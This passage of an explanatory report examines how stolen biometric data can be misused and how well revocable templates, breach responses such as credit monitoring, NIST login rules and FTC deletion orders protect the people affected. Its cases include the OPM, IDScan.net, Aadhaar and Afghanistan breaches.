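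One evaluation of PolyProtect used photographs of 942 people from a field project in Ethiopia and varied the overlap between neighbouring groups of numbers. The table gives results at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, where the unprotected system accepted 94.3% of genuine comparisons.

| Overlap | Genuine comparisons accepted, secrets safe | Genuine comparisons accepted, impostors have the secrets | Embeddings the attacker recovered from one template |
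|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 95.7% | 92.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 96.4% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Faces still provided most of the recognition accuracy after the secrets leaked, unlike the dusty fingerprints in the same study. But the most accurate setting also exposes nearly everyone to attack. An overlap of 5 isn't safe either. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.8% to 35% when the false match rate was set to 1 in 1,000, which lets a rougher copy pass. Even at an overlap of 4 or less, an attacker who combined templates made from the same embedding was more likely to succeed with each one added.

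Stragapede and colleagues repeated the inversion test on fingerprint embeddings from 119 people in Ghana and recovered 92% of them at an overlap of 6. The fingerprint network was so inaccurate that they had to use thresholds that accepted 1% or 10% of strangers, so the result is weak evidence about fingerprints in general.

They also measured linkability on a scale from 0, where nobody can tell whether two templates belong to the same person, to 1, where it is always possible. Unprotected face embeddings scored 0.76 and protected ones about 0.08. Screening out unlucky choices of secrets lowered the protected score slightly more. However, the measure compares the protected templates directly with each other, so it doesn't account for a thief who has the secrets. At an overlap of 6, such a thief could recover nearly all the embeddings and compare those instead, but the score is still about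 0.08.

Stolen keys can also expose personal attributes. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* that cancelable schemes scramble a template as a whole and don't specifically hide sex, age or ethnicity. Anyone with the key may be able to partly undo the scrambling and estimate these attributes.

One proposed defence is to remove information about sex, age and ethnicity from the embedding before scrambling it. The method re-expresses the embedding as separate components, trains decision trees to predict the three attributes, and deletes the components that the trees rely on most. It then applies BioHashing, index-of-maximum hashing or a similar method based on a small random neural network. When an attacker had the keys, removing the components first made estimates of the three attributes less accurate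 than scrambling alone did, and recognition was no worse.

The second result is surprising, because Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues proved that hiding such attributes reduces recognition accuracy. Melzi and colleagues reduce the leakage but do not eliminate it, so the loss of accuracy may be too small to notice.

### Retraining the network

Bhatta and colleagues propose a way to revoke templates without transforming them. They trained the same face recognition network ten times on the same photographs with identical settings. Each run produced a different network because training involves random choices. The ten networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 97.49% on five standard tests with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. Their scores for genuine pairs and for strangers also had nearly the same distributions, so an operator could use one match threshold for all ten.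 Vision transformers, a newer type of network, varied more from run to run, and Bhatta and colleagues consider them less suitable.

They then took two photographs of the same person and put one through the first copy and the other through the second. The scores were as low as those for photographs of two different people, and typically lower. For the detailed test they chose photographs of Black and white women, two groups for whom recognition tends to be less accurate. They compared all 45 pairs of copies, and the highest score for two photographs of the same person was below the match threshold.

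In the system Bhatta and colleagues propose, a list records which copy of the recognition model the operator uses for each customer. If a customer's template leaks, the operator moves her to another copy and computes a new template from a stored photograph or a new one. Nobody else has to enrol again. The operator can repeat this as often as necessary, and each copy takes 10 to 18 hours to train on four graphics processors. Bhatta and colleagues argue that this is a small burden for operators, who may already have to recompute every template when they upgrade their recognition software.

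They conclude that the Illinois finding that victims have "no recourse" rests on a misunderstanding. Bowyer discloses that he sits on the advisory board of FaceTec, which sells face verification. Others can check the measurements because the code is public, but the company has an interest in how legislators see the technology.

#### Rebuilding the face first

The experiment is convincing about a thief who submits the stolen embedding unaltered. Bhatta and colleagues argue that rebuilding the face would be hard because the thief would need precise knowledge of the network's design and training. But Shen and colleagues did not need that knowledge to attack ArcFace. They only had to run photographs through it.

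Switching to a new copy of the network does not stop a rebuilt face from working, since the new copy must also recognise that face. In the LFW test, ElasticFace accepted 94% of faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. This resembles an operator switching networks and taking a new picture. Shen and colleagues did not test retrained copies of a single network, but such copies should be more alike than two networks with different training methods.

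Retraining helps more if the operator has kept its network private and withdraws the old copy before the thief can use it. The thief then can't run photographs through the old network to train an attack and has to use a universal attack, which succeeds less than half the time.

#### Translating the embedding

Another possibility is to convert the stolen embedding into the new copy's format. A low score between two copies doesn't mean that they represent faces in unrelated ways. They may represent them in much the same way along different axes. Suppose one copy turns a face into (0.8, 0.6), and the other gives every face the same coordinates after a quarter turn. This face becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The score between the two is

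0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

This is a stranger's score, but anyone who knows about the quarter turn can convert one embedding into the other exactly.

Real face networks behave rather like this. In *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021), David McNeely-White and colleagues at Colorado State University fitted linear transformations between the embeddings of ten existing networks with various designs and training data. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the networks accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average when both embeddings came from the same network, and 95% when one was transformed from a different network's embedding. Using only a rotation gave 91%. The researchers also used the idea to identify the people behind anonymous embeddings.

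They used a much looser threshold than Bhatta and colleagues and did not test retrained copies of one network. However, copies that share a design and training data should be easier to align. If so, retraining works much like the random key in BioHashing. This key is weak because all customers on the same copy share it, and someone who can run photographs through both copies can probably work it out.

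#### The premise about public photographs

If people's photographs are already public, as Bhatta and colleagues expect, a thief hardly needs the template, because he can submit one of those photographs and the retrained copy will compute a valid embedding from it. Retraining then protects only against a thief who can insert an embedding into the system but not an image.

The premise is wrong for someone who has no pictures online. Their leaked embedding is more useful to a thief, because it can reveal a face the thief could not otherwise find, and retraining does not prevent this. Bhatta and colleagues accept part of this objection. They stress that operators still need strong liveness detection against people who use photographs, and present revocation as the answer to stolen templates.

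Bhatta and colleagues' method lets an operator cancel a template with almost no loss of accuracy. It would also prevent a bank and an employer from linking their records by comparing embeddings directly, as long as they used different copies. But it doesn't refute the Illinois legislators, because Bhatta and colleagues take "biometric identity" to mean the template, while the legislators were writing about bodies.

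### How well researchers test their own schemes

In their 2021 survey, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel complained that designers of face template protection rarely attack their own work. Of the 40 entries in their comparison, 39 include a test of recognition accuracy, but only 11 include an experiment on recovering the original face or embedding. Even fewer include one on linking templates, and only three include both experiments. Where they ran no experiment, designers relied on theoretical estimates or simply implied that a new key would make templates unlinkable. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel also looked for public code and test procedures, and concluded that other researchers would struggle to reproduce most of the findings.

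Simon Hanisch, Julian Todt and colleagues found a similar problem with anonymised biometrics, such as blurred faces and altered recordings of people walking. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2024), they argue that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well anonymisation works because they assume a weak attacker who doesn't know about the anonymisation. They propose testing against an attacker who does.

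Testing practice has improved in some work since 2021. Prabhakar and colleagues, Stragapede and colleagues, and Melzi and colleagues ran tests in which the attacker has everything the system stores or holds the secret keys. Melzi and colleagues have published their code. Stragapede and colleagues plan to publish theirs but can't release the photographs because of privacy agreements with participants.

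In 2025, Stragapede and colleagues still found no thorough study of what an attacker with full access could extract from schemes in which a neural network learns how to protect the template. Melzi and colleagues also warn that evaluations may overstate how well cancelable schemes meet privacy requirements.

The attacks are often easier to reproduce than the defences. Shen and colleagues list 17 methods for inverting face templates, including their own, and 14 have public code.

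### From a rebuilt face to a successful fraud

In the inversion studies, an attack counts as successful when recognition software accepts the rebuilt image. Dai and colleagues explicitly assume, for simplicity, that the attacker can insert the image directly into the system as if it were a new query. A real thief has to bypass the camera or show it something, and liveness detection may stop him. For a fingerprint, he also has to turn the image into an object that works on the sensor.

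None of the attacks described here was tested against liveness detection. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could fool the face login on a large fraction of smartphones. A rebuilt face may not work as well as a good print, because some of the attacks produce small images. Those in Prabhakar and colleagues' attack were 64 pixels square and those in the attack on ArcFace were 128, although the universal attack produces images of 1,024.

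The success rates therefore apply only once somebody has mounted the attack and got the image into the system. Suppose that the network accepts a rebuilt face 94% of the time, and that liveness detection lets through 7% of fakes, the limit NIST recommends. If the two checks are independent, the thief gets in about once in 15 attempts:

0.94 × 0.07 ≈ 0.066

The experiments also can't show how often criminals attempt these attacks. A thief needs a stolen database, some technical skill and usually access to the right network, and may find it easier to look for the victim's photograph online.

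A stalker or hostile government that wants to identify the person behind an embedding can put the rebuilt face into a face search engine, without having to pass a liveness check. For them, the 94% figure is a better guide to their chances than one in 15.

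## Biometric breaches and what was done for the people affected

Laboratory attacks show what a thief could do with stolen biometric data, but not how often thieves do it. Breach cases give some evidence of how often it happens, and much clearer evidence of how organisations treat the people affected. Most organisations offer credit monitoring, which alerts people to new loans and accounts in their names. That is a sensible response to a stolen Social Security number, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a copied fingerprint or identifying someone from their face.

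### The US Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the US federal workforce, disclosed two intrusions. One exposed the personnel files of 4.2 million people. The other exposed 21.5 million people's records from background investigations, which OPM then ran for federal jobs and security clearances. Allowing for overlap, the intrusions affected 22.1 million people, according to *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* (DiMolfetta, 2026). American officials pointed to China, but President Xi Jinping denied that his government was responsible.

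Some of the records included fingerprints, which OPM collects so that the FBI can check applicants for a criminal record. OPM first estimated that the thieves had the prints of 1.1 million people. In September 2015, OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million because staff had found archived records that nobody had yet analysed. Ten years later, a letter to the agency from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) still gave the figure as 1.1 million.

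FBI checks normally use full fingerprint images, and anyone with an image can compute a template from it for any system. The thieves also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms, but applicants could change those.

#### The promise to keep watch

OPM told victims that federal experts believed the ability to misuse fingerprint data was then limited, but that this could change as technology evolved. It announced that a working group including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and other intelligence agencies would review how adversaries might misuse the prints and look for ways to prevent it. The government said it would tell victims if new methods of misuse appeared.

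When Fortune (2015) asked OPM to explain the risk, a spokesperson referred the question to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. OPM set no deadline for the group's report, and the group does not appear to have published any findings. The experts' judgement was probably right in 2015, but someone should publicly reassess a risk that may grow for decades, and nobody seems to have done so.

Members of Congress also wanted to know whether people whose fingerprints had leaked would get extra protection. According to OPM's *FAQs for Congressional Offices Regarding Notifications to Individuals* (2015), they would get the same package as every other victim. One part of the package was close to relevant to stolen fingerprints, since the company providing it monitored arrest and court records for misuse of a person's identity.

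#### Ten years of monitoring

OPM initially offered three years of credit and identity monitoring, help restoring a stolen identity, and up to $1 million of insurance. Congress later required ten years of coverage and $5 million of insurance. The agency signed two contracts with the same company, worth $340 million and up to $416 million, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds*.

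The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in *Data Breaches* (2019). By September 2018, about three million people, or 13% of those affected, had used the services. The insurance had paid 61 of 81 claims, a total of $112,000. By that November, OPM had spent about $361 million, or about $120 for each person who used the services and over $3,000 for each dollar of insurance paid. The company had also resolved about 27,000 cases of identity theft. If that help were the only benefit, it would have cost more than $13,000 a case.

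The low number of claims does not show that the breach did little harm. This kind of insurance mostly repays what people spend on restoring their identity and credit records, not the money a thief took, and restoring an identity seldom costs much. The insurance also covered identity theft from any source, so some or all of the 61 claims may have been unrelated to the OPM breach. An intelligence officer whose cover was exposed would have had nothing to claim for. A later legal settlement was limited too, paying only people who could demonstrate financial hardship. About 5,000 people received $4.8 million of the $63 million available.

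OPM started telling people in late 2025 that their coverage would end. It had considered and rejected an extension, citing the high cost and the very low number of claims. The coverage provider then emailed people offers to renew at their own expense, with "you're unprotected" in the subject line. One former employee told Government Executive that the decision was disturbing because China still has the data. A senior official whose own data leaked thought ten years was enough and people should look after their own credit.

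In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Reducing the Effects of the Cyberattack on OPM Victims Enduring Response* bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would extend the coverage for life. The Senate referred it to a committee, and there is no sign that Congress passed it before the programme's end date of 30 September. Similar earlier bills had failed.

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) argues that the dangers of the breach "cannot be remedied, only mitigated". That seems right about the fingerprints, but it is a weak argument for the bill's lifetime credit monitoring, which does little against a foreign intelligence service. The bill would help more by letting agencies reimburse staff for services that remove their personal information from the internet, which makes it harder to find a person from their name.

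Even replaceable identifiers may be irrevocable in practice. The Illinois legislators contrasted biometrics with Social Security numbers because people can change the latter. The government reportedly gave new numbers to some of the people whose Social Security numbers were visible in the Kennedy assassination files it released in 2025. That option is open to hundreds of people at a time, but Warner's office notes that it wasn't practicable for the 21 million people in the OPM breach.

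#### Misuse, confirmed and otherwise

Officials worried most that the stolen fingerprints would unmask spies. The prints would reveal the real identity of an intelligence officer travelling under a false name, as The Christian Science Monitor's *OPM* explained. Officials had seen no evidence of this by September 2015, according to MPR News' *OPM now says more than 5 million fingerprints were stolen in cyberattack* (2015).

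The other stolen records created a similar danger because they included background checks on State Department employees. Chinese intelligence could compare them with the staff of the US embassy in Beijing and suspect anyone who was missing from them. The only remedy for CIA officers there was to leave, and the *Washington Post* reported that month that the CIA had withdrawn officers as a precaution.

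In June 2018, prosecutors announced that a Maryland woman had pleaded guilty to taking out loans in the names of OPM victims at Langley Federal Credit Union in Virginia, which suggested that ordinary criminals had obtained the data too. They corrected the announcement three days later, and the new version, the Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018), does not specify the source of the data. Nextgov's *DOJ Admits Error Linking ID Theft Case to OPM Breach* (2018) reports that a senior official then told Warner that the victims had employment and location in common, so their details might have come from somewhere else.

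The credit union serves mostly public-sector workers, so many of its members would have been in the OPM files no matter who stole their details. The fraudsters also applied for the loans online, so the loans didn't involve fingerprints. There is no publicly known case of someone using a fingerprint from the OPM files.

### NYC Health + Hospitals

The New York hospital breach involved fewer people than OPM's but is more typical of what a victim can expect. NYC Health + Hospitals noticed suspicious activity on 2 February 2026 and says it secured its network at once, yet it dates the intruder's access to 11 February. It thinks the intruder may have got in through a breach at a supplier.

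The healthcare provider offered monitoring to everybody who had worked there or been a patient since 2020, whether or not their own data had leaked. People didn't have to prove anything to get it, but someone whose palm print leaked got the same help as someone whose insurance number leaked.

The hospital system's notice doesn't specify whose prints the files contained, or whether they were images or templates. OPM did slightly better, because its letters told each person whether their fingerprints were among the stolen data. The hospitals could cancel stolen templates and enrol people again, but that would not help much if the intruder took images. No fraud involving the hospital prints has come to light, but only a few months have passed.

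### Driving licences for sale

A driving licence links a portrait to a name, an address and a date of birth, whereas a fingerprint image alone doesn't reveal a name. In KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs described a new service called Nexus that sold scans of identity documents on the dark web. He traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose software checks customers' documents for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. The company later published its own account, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026). The table lists separately what each party claimed or found.

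| | Seller's claim | What KrebsOnSecurity found | What IDScan.net confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 153 million licences, and documents on more than 170 million people | A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results | Gave no number |
| Contents | Licences, identity cards, travel documents and medical cards, with photographs in some records | Front and back of licences, some also in infrared and ultraviolet | Names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers, depending on the customer |
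| Source | A major identity verification company | Scan times matched trips, many involving car rental from Hertz, a listed client | Intruder had access to part of its VeriScan platform |
| Period | More than a year | One scan dated from June 2025 | 4 April to 2 September 2026 |

The search results imply about 172 million records, which fits the seller's claim, but a person who rented a car three times may have three records. Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up. He found nine, all of whom had been travelling on or close to the date of their scan. They aren't a random sample, but a fabricated database could hardly have matched their movements. The company has not confirmed that its systems were the source of the Nexus scans, or that the intruder took photographs.

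The seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year, but the company says the intruder arrived in April 2026. The scan from June 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because an intruder who arrived in April could have copied images that the company had kept since the previous summer. If that happened, deleting each scan soon after the check would have protected most of these people. Caesars Entertainment said it hadn't used the software since February 2025 and had not authorised the company to keep its data.

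IDScan.net offered free credit monitoring and identity protection. It said it knew of no misuse, which is accurate only if offering the scans for sale is not misuse. Nexus went offline shortly after Krebs published his article, and the FBI opened an investigation. Krebs later wrote that nobody he knew had a copy of the database, but the people who ran the site presumably still have one.

A motor vehicle agency can cancel a licence and issue another with a new number, but the new one will show the same face. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that people commonly use licences to prove their identity when opening new lines of credit. He said the service could also endanger people in hiding, such as those who have fled a violent partner or entered witness protection. They can't change their appearance enough to fool modern face matching software.

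The extent of this danger depends on who has the data. A customer who buys single records has to know whom to look for, and might then learn a victim's new address. Someone with the whole collection could use a photograph taken in the street to search for a person's name.

### Copied thumbprints in India

The fraud in India is the best evidence that criminals will copy fingerprints when it is profitable. The country's identity system, Aadhaar, holds the fingerprints, irises and photographs of more than a billion people and assigns each of them a 12-digit number. Banks use it to let customers withdraw cash from village agents who carry fingerprint readers. Instead of using a card or PIN, the customer names her bank, gives her Aadhaar number and presses a finger on the reader.

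In India, letting people withdraw money with a fingerprint and an Aadhaar number, the national ID number, helps those who live far from a bank or can't read, but it makes a copied fingerprint worth money. Police in several states have arrested gangs that took thumbprints from property deeds, which land registries had scanned and put online. The gangs made copies in silicone or similar materials, matched them with Aadhaar numbers that had leaked elsewhere, and withdrew money from the owners' accounts. In 2018, police in the state of Telangana arrested a mobile phone dealer who had used prints from deeds to activate SIM cards in other people's names.

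The fingerprints came from documents that people had signed with their thumbs, sometimes long before the payment system existed, so nobody had to break into the Aadhaar database. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the database, maintains that its biometric records have never leaked. Even perfect protection of the stored templates would not have prevented the fraud, because a fake thumb placed on the reader produced a valid template.

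India's cybercrime coordination centre reportedly attributed about a tenth of the financial cybercrime in 2023 to this payment system. Not all of that involved copied fingerprints, since some agents cheat their customers. Under the central bank's rules, customers bear no loss from a third-party breach if they report it within three working days, but those who get no phone alerts may not notice in time.

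Registries came under pressure to hide the prints on published deeds. In 2023, the identity authority introduced software that detects copied fingerprints by examining the fingerprint image as well as the pattern of ridge endings. People can also lock their biometrics on the authority's website or app. While the lock is on, no bank or other service can use their fingerprints, irises or face to confirm their identity. They can unlock them briefly for a transaction.

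For fingerprints, the lock is the closest equivalent to the credit freeze that the New York hospitals recommend for Social Security numbers. The thief still has a working copy of the fingerprint, but the system stops accepting that fingerprint from anyone. This works because one authority answers every request to check a fingerprint. No comparable body exists for the many separate companies that hold Americans' fingerprints.

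The lock is off unless people turn it on, which requires a mobile phone registered with the authority. Some of the people who rely most on fingerprint payments are the least able to use the lock, and anyone who forgets to unlock it can't get cash.

### The devices left in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the danger was that the Taliban could use biometric data to identify people accurately. For years, US forces and the Afghan government collected iris scans, fingerprints and photographs from soldiers, police officers and others who worked for them, and from suspected insurgents. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, *The Intercept* reported that the Taliban had seized some of the handheld readers that American troops had used to collect and check this data.

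*MIT Technology Review* later reported that the biometric readers gave only limited access to records held on remote servers. It considered the Afghan government's own databases more dangerous, especially the payroll system for the army and police. That system held about half a million records, with dozens of details on each person, and its designers had made no plan for deleting the records if the government fell.

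In 2022, German security researchers bought several biometric readers on eBay. One, which cost $68, still contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The *New York Times*, which reported the purchase, found that the device was last used near Kandahar in 2012.

There is some evidence of misuse, but little of it can be used to count cases. In 2016, Afghan officials said that Taliban fighters had stopped buses in Kunduz province, used a biometric reader to pick out members of the security forces, and killed some of the passengers. Human Rights Watch (2022) interviewed a former commander who said that the Taliban had scanned his irises and fingerprints while holding him in Kandahar. It is hard to establish whether a match with a captured database led to any particular arrest or killing, since the Taliban could also have identified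 people through neighbours, payslips or informers.

Most safeguards for biometric logins are useless when a guard at a checkpoint is trying to identify someone. Liveness detection doesn't help because the person is alive and presents a real finger. A second factor doesn't help because the guard can identify them without a password. The victims received no credit monitoring and, in most cases, no notice. They could destroy documents, stay away from checkpoints or leave the country. The people who ran the databases could have protected them by collecting less data or by deleting the records before losing control of them.

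### Which remedy addresses which harm

The remedies either help after a theft or make the stolen data less useful. Few affect unmasking.

| Remedy | Against impersonation | Against unmasking and tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Lets people take other steps | Lets people in danger move or change plans |
| Credit and identity monitoring | Detects some fraud after it happens | Nothing |
| Insurance | Repays some expenses | Nothing |
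| Credit freeze | Prevents new credit accounts in a person's name | Nothing |
| Re-enrolment with a new template | Stops reuse of the stolen template, but not of a photograph or fake finger | Can stop someone linking old and new records, if the templates are unlinkable |
| Locking the biometric | Stops any use of it in that system | Nothing |
| Required second factor | Stops a thief who has only the biometric | Nothing |
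| Liveness detection | Stops many copies | Nothing |
| Ceasing to accept the trait | Removes the reason to copy it | Helps only if the operator also deletes the data |

Organisations usually choose from the top of this list. US companies now routinely offer credit monitoring, and some states require it, but GAO found no study of whether people who use it suffer less fraud or discover it sooner. In a government survey of identity theft in 2016, only about 1.4% of victims had discovered the theft through a credit report or monitoring service, while 48% had heard from their bank or another financial institution. For 85% of victims, the latest incident involved only an existing account, which credit monitoring doesn't cover. GAO had already pointed out in *Identity Theft Services* (2017) that even when a thief opens a new account, monitoring "does not prevent such fraud".

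A credit freeze prevents one kind of fraud, and it has been free since 2018. The three main credit agencies must put it in place within one working day and lift it within an hour. Shortly before the law changed, only about 0.3% of Americans with a credit file had one. A freeze doesn't prevent fraud involving tax refunds, medical care or existing accounts, and it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen print to fool a fingerprint reader. It will still help some of the people whose prints leaked, because their Social Security numbers often leaked too.

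Some of the researchers GAO consulted recommended face and fingerprint recognition to make stolen personal details less useful to thieves. This could well reduce fraud with leaked Social Security numbers, but if organisations run the checks from central databases, the face and fingerprint data they hold could be stolen in a later breach. IDScan.net had licence scans because businesses wanted to verify their customers' identities.

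The most complete remedy for impersonation is to stop accepting the biometric trait, but organisations seem less willing to offer this than any other remedy. They would have to give everyone who used the trait another way to gain access. This remedy also doesn't retrieve any data, so regulators sometimes order operators to delete their databases as well.

### One factor among several

In its login rules, NIST tries to build in several of these remedies before a breach happens. Because a biometric is not a secret, NIST accepts it only together with a physical device and prefers the comparison to take place on that device.

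When a user enrols, her phone stores her fingerprint template in a protected chip and creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the bank. At each login the bank sends the phone a random number. The user presses her finger on the sensor, and if it matches, the phone signs the number with the private key. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It never receives the fingerprint, so an intruder who copies the bank's database gets only public keys.

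If a user's phone goes missing, the bank cancels its public key and she enrols another phone with the same finger. This gives her much of the protection that revocable templates are meant to provide, because the bank relies on the key. But someone who steals the phone and has a good copy of her fingerprint can get into her account until she reports the loss.

NIST also limits repeated attempts. A system may allow five failures in a row, or ten if it has liveness detection, before it must slow down further attempts or ask for something else. Suppose that a fake succeeds once in 15 tries, as in the earlier estimate for a rebuilt face. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in within ten tries is

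1 − (1 − 0.066)^10 ≈ 0.49

Repeated attempts with the same fake are probably not independent, so the true chance may be lower. Still, a limit of ten tries does little against a good copy, and the main protection is that the thief doesn't have the phone.

NIST allows matching on a central server only from specific registered devices and with template protection that makes revocation possible. In the Indian payments, by contrast, the fingerprint reader belongs to the agent, so the customer supplies only her finger and a number that may have leaked.

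These rules bind US government services, not companies, and they cover logging in to an existing account. Someone who opens an account remotely has no registered device yet, so the provider may compare a selfie with the portrait on a driving licence. A thief with a stolen scan of the licence has both the document details and the portrait, and can use the portrait to make a fake video. NIST's 2025 revision added requirements against forged images and against video fed directly into the system instead of coming from a camera.

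### What the cases can and cannot prove

Investigators can rarely trace a fraud to a particular breach. In the Langley prosecution, the government had a guilty plea, known victims and a list of people in the OPM files, but still couldn't tell where the fraudsters had got their data. Many people's details have leaked several times, and a fake fingerprint doesn't show which database it came from.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence of known cases proves. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 5.6 million people in the OPM fingerprint files suffered some misuse of their prints, and that investigators traced one such case in 1,000 back to the breach. Both numbers are invented. There would be 560 victims, and on average 0.56 traced cases. The chance of no traced case at all would be

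e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57

So we would expect to hear of no cases even if there were hundreds of victims. If one person in 100 had suffered misuse, there would be 56,000 victims and about 56 traced cases, and the public would almost certainly have heard of at least one. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against mass fraud with the OPM prints, but only weak evidence against harm to a few hundred people.

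Who stole the data also affects how soon it is used. A criminal has a reason to use it quickly, before people change their passwords or banks cancel their cards. GAO reports that a state can wait much longer, and may never use the data in a way that shows up in a bank statement. A record can also become more valuable with time because, as DiMolfetta points out, someone who was a junior employee in 2015 may hold a sensitive post now.

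This also weakens OPM's argument for ending its programme. The small number of claims in recent years suggests that criminals weren't using the data for financial fraud, which is what the insurance covered. It is almost no evidence about espionage, which officials had suspected from the start. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to store face templates, waiting was worthwhile only if the company would learn of misuse at least two times out of three. If the OPM case is any guide, the chance of learning of misuse after a theft by a foreign state is far lower.

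The better-known cases are also a poor guide to which harms are common. Fraud in India came to light because people lost money from their accounts and complained. A woman whose former partner finds her from a stolen licence scan may never learn how he did it. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of harm from impersonation and understate the share from unmasking.

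## Court and regulator orders to delete faces and models

When an organisation has collected faces or voices unlawfully, a court or regulator can order it to delete them, along with any models trained on them. This is possible because the holder is known, whereas after a breach nobody knows who has the copies. These orders work best against a company that wants to keep trading in the regulator's country, and badly against a foreign company that refuses to comply. They can't reverse what other people have already done with the data.

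### Everalbum's photographs and models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app for phones, and in 2017 added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law), the feature was on by default, and most users outside the EU couldn't turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It trained facial recognition software on faces from users' albums and sold the software to other businesses under the name Paravision.

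The settlement, final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photographs and videos of users who had left the app. The company also had to delete face embeddings derived from users' photographs, as World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* noted, and the models trained on them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, quotes the settlement's definition of these models, which covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app. A model trained on ten million faces would count even if only one came from the app, so the FTC did not have to determine how much of anyone's face it had retained.

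The foundation thought the Everalbum settlement was the FTC's first of its kind, although a 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which is a reason to take away a company's profit. Users gained more from the deletion of their photographs and embeddings than from the deletion of the model, because any other face recognition network could recognise them about as well.

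Paravision said the software it released in September 2020 used no Ever photographs, so the company seems to have lost mainly models it had already replaced. Deleting them couldn't undo any searches that customers had run. The FTC required a compliance report after a year and agreed to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. Such a report can show that a company deleted its files, but it can't rule out that someone kept a copy.

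### Rite Aid's watchlist

In 2023 the FTC ordered Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to delete face embeddings it had obtained before 2018. That December it settled with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to compare customers with a list of suspected wrongdoers, and staff had followed, searched or accused people whom the software misidentified. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy, enforce image quality or train its staff properly, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for five years and delete the pictures and any data, models and algorithms derived from them.

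Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* reports that Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies of the pictures. This clause goes further than most, but it works only if Rite Aid knows who has the pictures and the recipients comply. It doesn't help a shopper whom a guard has already searched in front of her neighbours. Deletion may even hurt her, because the record of the match is her best evidence that the software was wrong.

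According to the FTC, Rite Aid could keep biometric data it collected later for no more than five years, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled. It closed its last shops in October 2025, so the ban no longer applies to anything.

### What a trained network keeps

Operators would rather remove one person's influence from a model than delete the whole model. Researchers call this machine unlearning. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data, and D′ the same data without that person. An unlearning procedure U succeeds if its result is nearly indistinguishable from a model that never saw her. For every set S of possible models,

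P(U(A(D)) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean better forgetting. Retraining from scratch without her photographs makes both zero. It takes less than a day for a network like the one Bhatta and colleagues used, but the operator would have to do it again for each new batch of requests.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021. The operator splits the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. If all of a person's pictures are in one part, forgetting her means retraining only one network. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 people ask at once and their pictures are spread randomly, the operator must on average retrain

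1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

of the networks. Each network also learns from less data, which tends to make it less accurate.

Making a face recognition network unlearn a person's photographs, even perfectly, does little to stop it recognising her. The network learns how faces differ in general, and operators routinely use it on people who weren't in its training data, so it will still recognise her if her template is in the database. In 2021 Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates but kept DeepFace, the network behind them. This gave Facebook's users most of the protection that deletion can give, as long as nobody enrols their photographs again.

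Image generators are different because they can store near-copies of their training pictures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, on the 350,000 pictures repeated most often in its training data. It reproduced about 100 of them almost exactly, including portraits of named people. Deleting the training data would leave those portraits inside the network.

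Removing a person's recordings from a voice generator's training data doesn't protect them if the generator can imitate people it wasn't trained on. Taesoo Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained such a generator to produce speech in randomly varying voices whenever it received a recording of someone who had opted out, and it could still imitate other people well. But the generator can only treat people who opted out differently if it retains something that distinguishes their voices from everyone else's.

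Unlearning can also look more successful than it is. In a 2025 paper on language models, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the material they were meant to forget, but this rose to 83% after compression to 4-bit numbers, a routine way of saving memory. The result concerns text and may not carry over to faces or voices, but a regulator who accepts unlearning instead of deletion should also test compressed versions of the model.

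### Clearview AI

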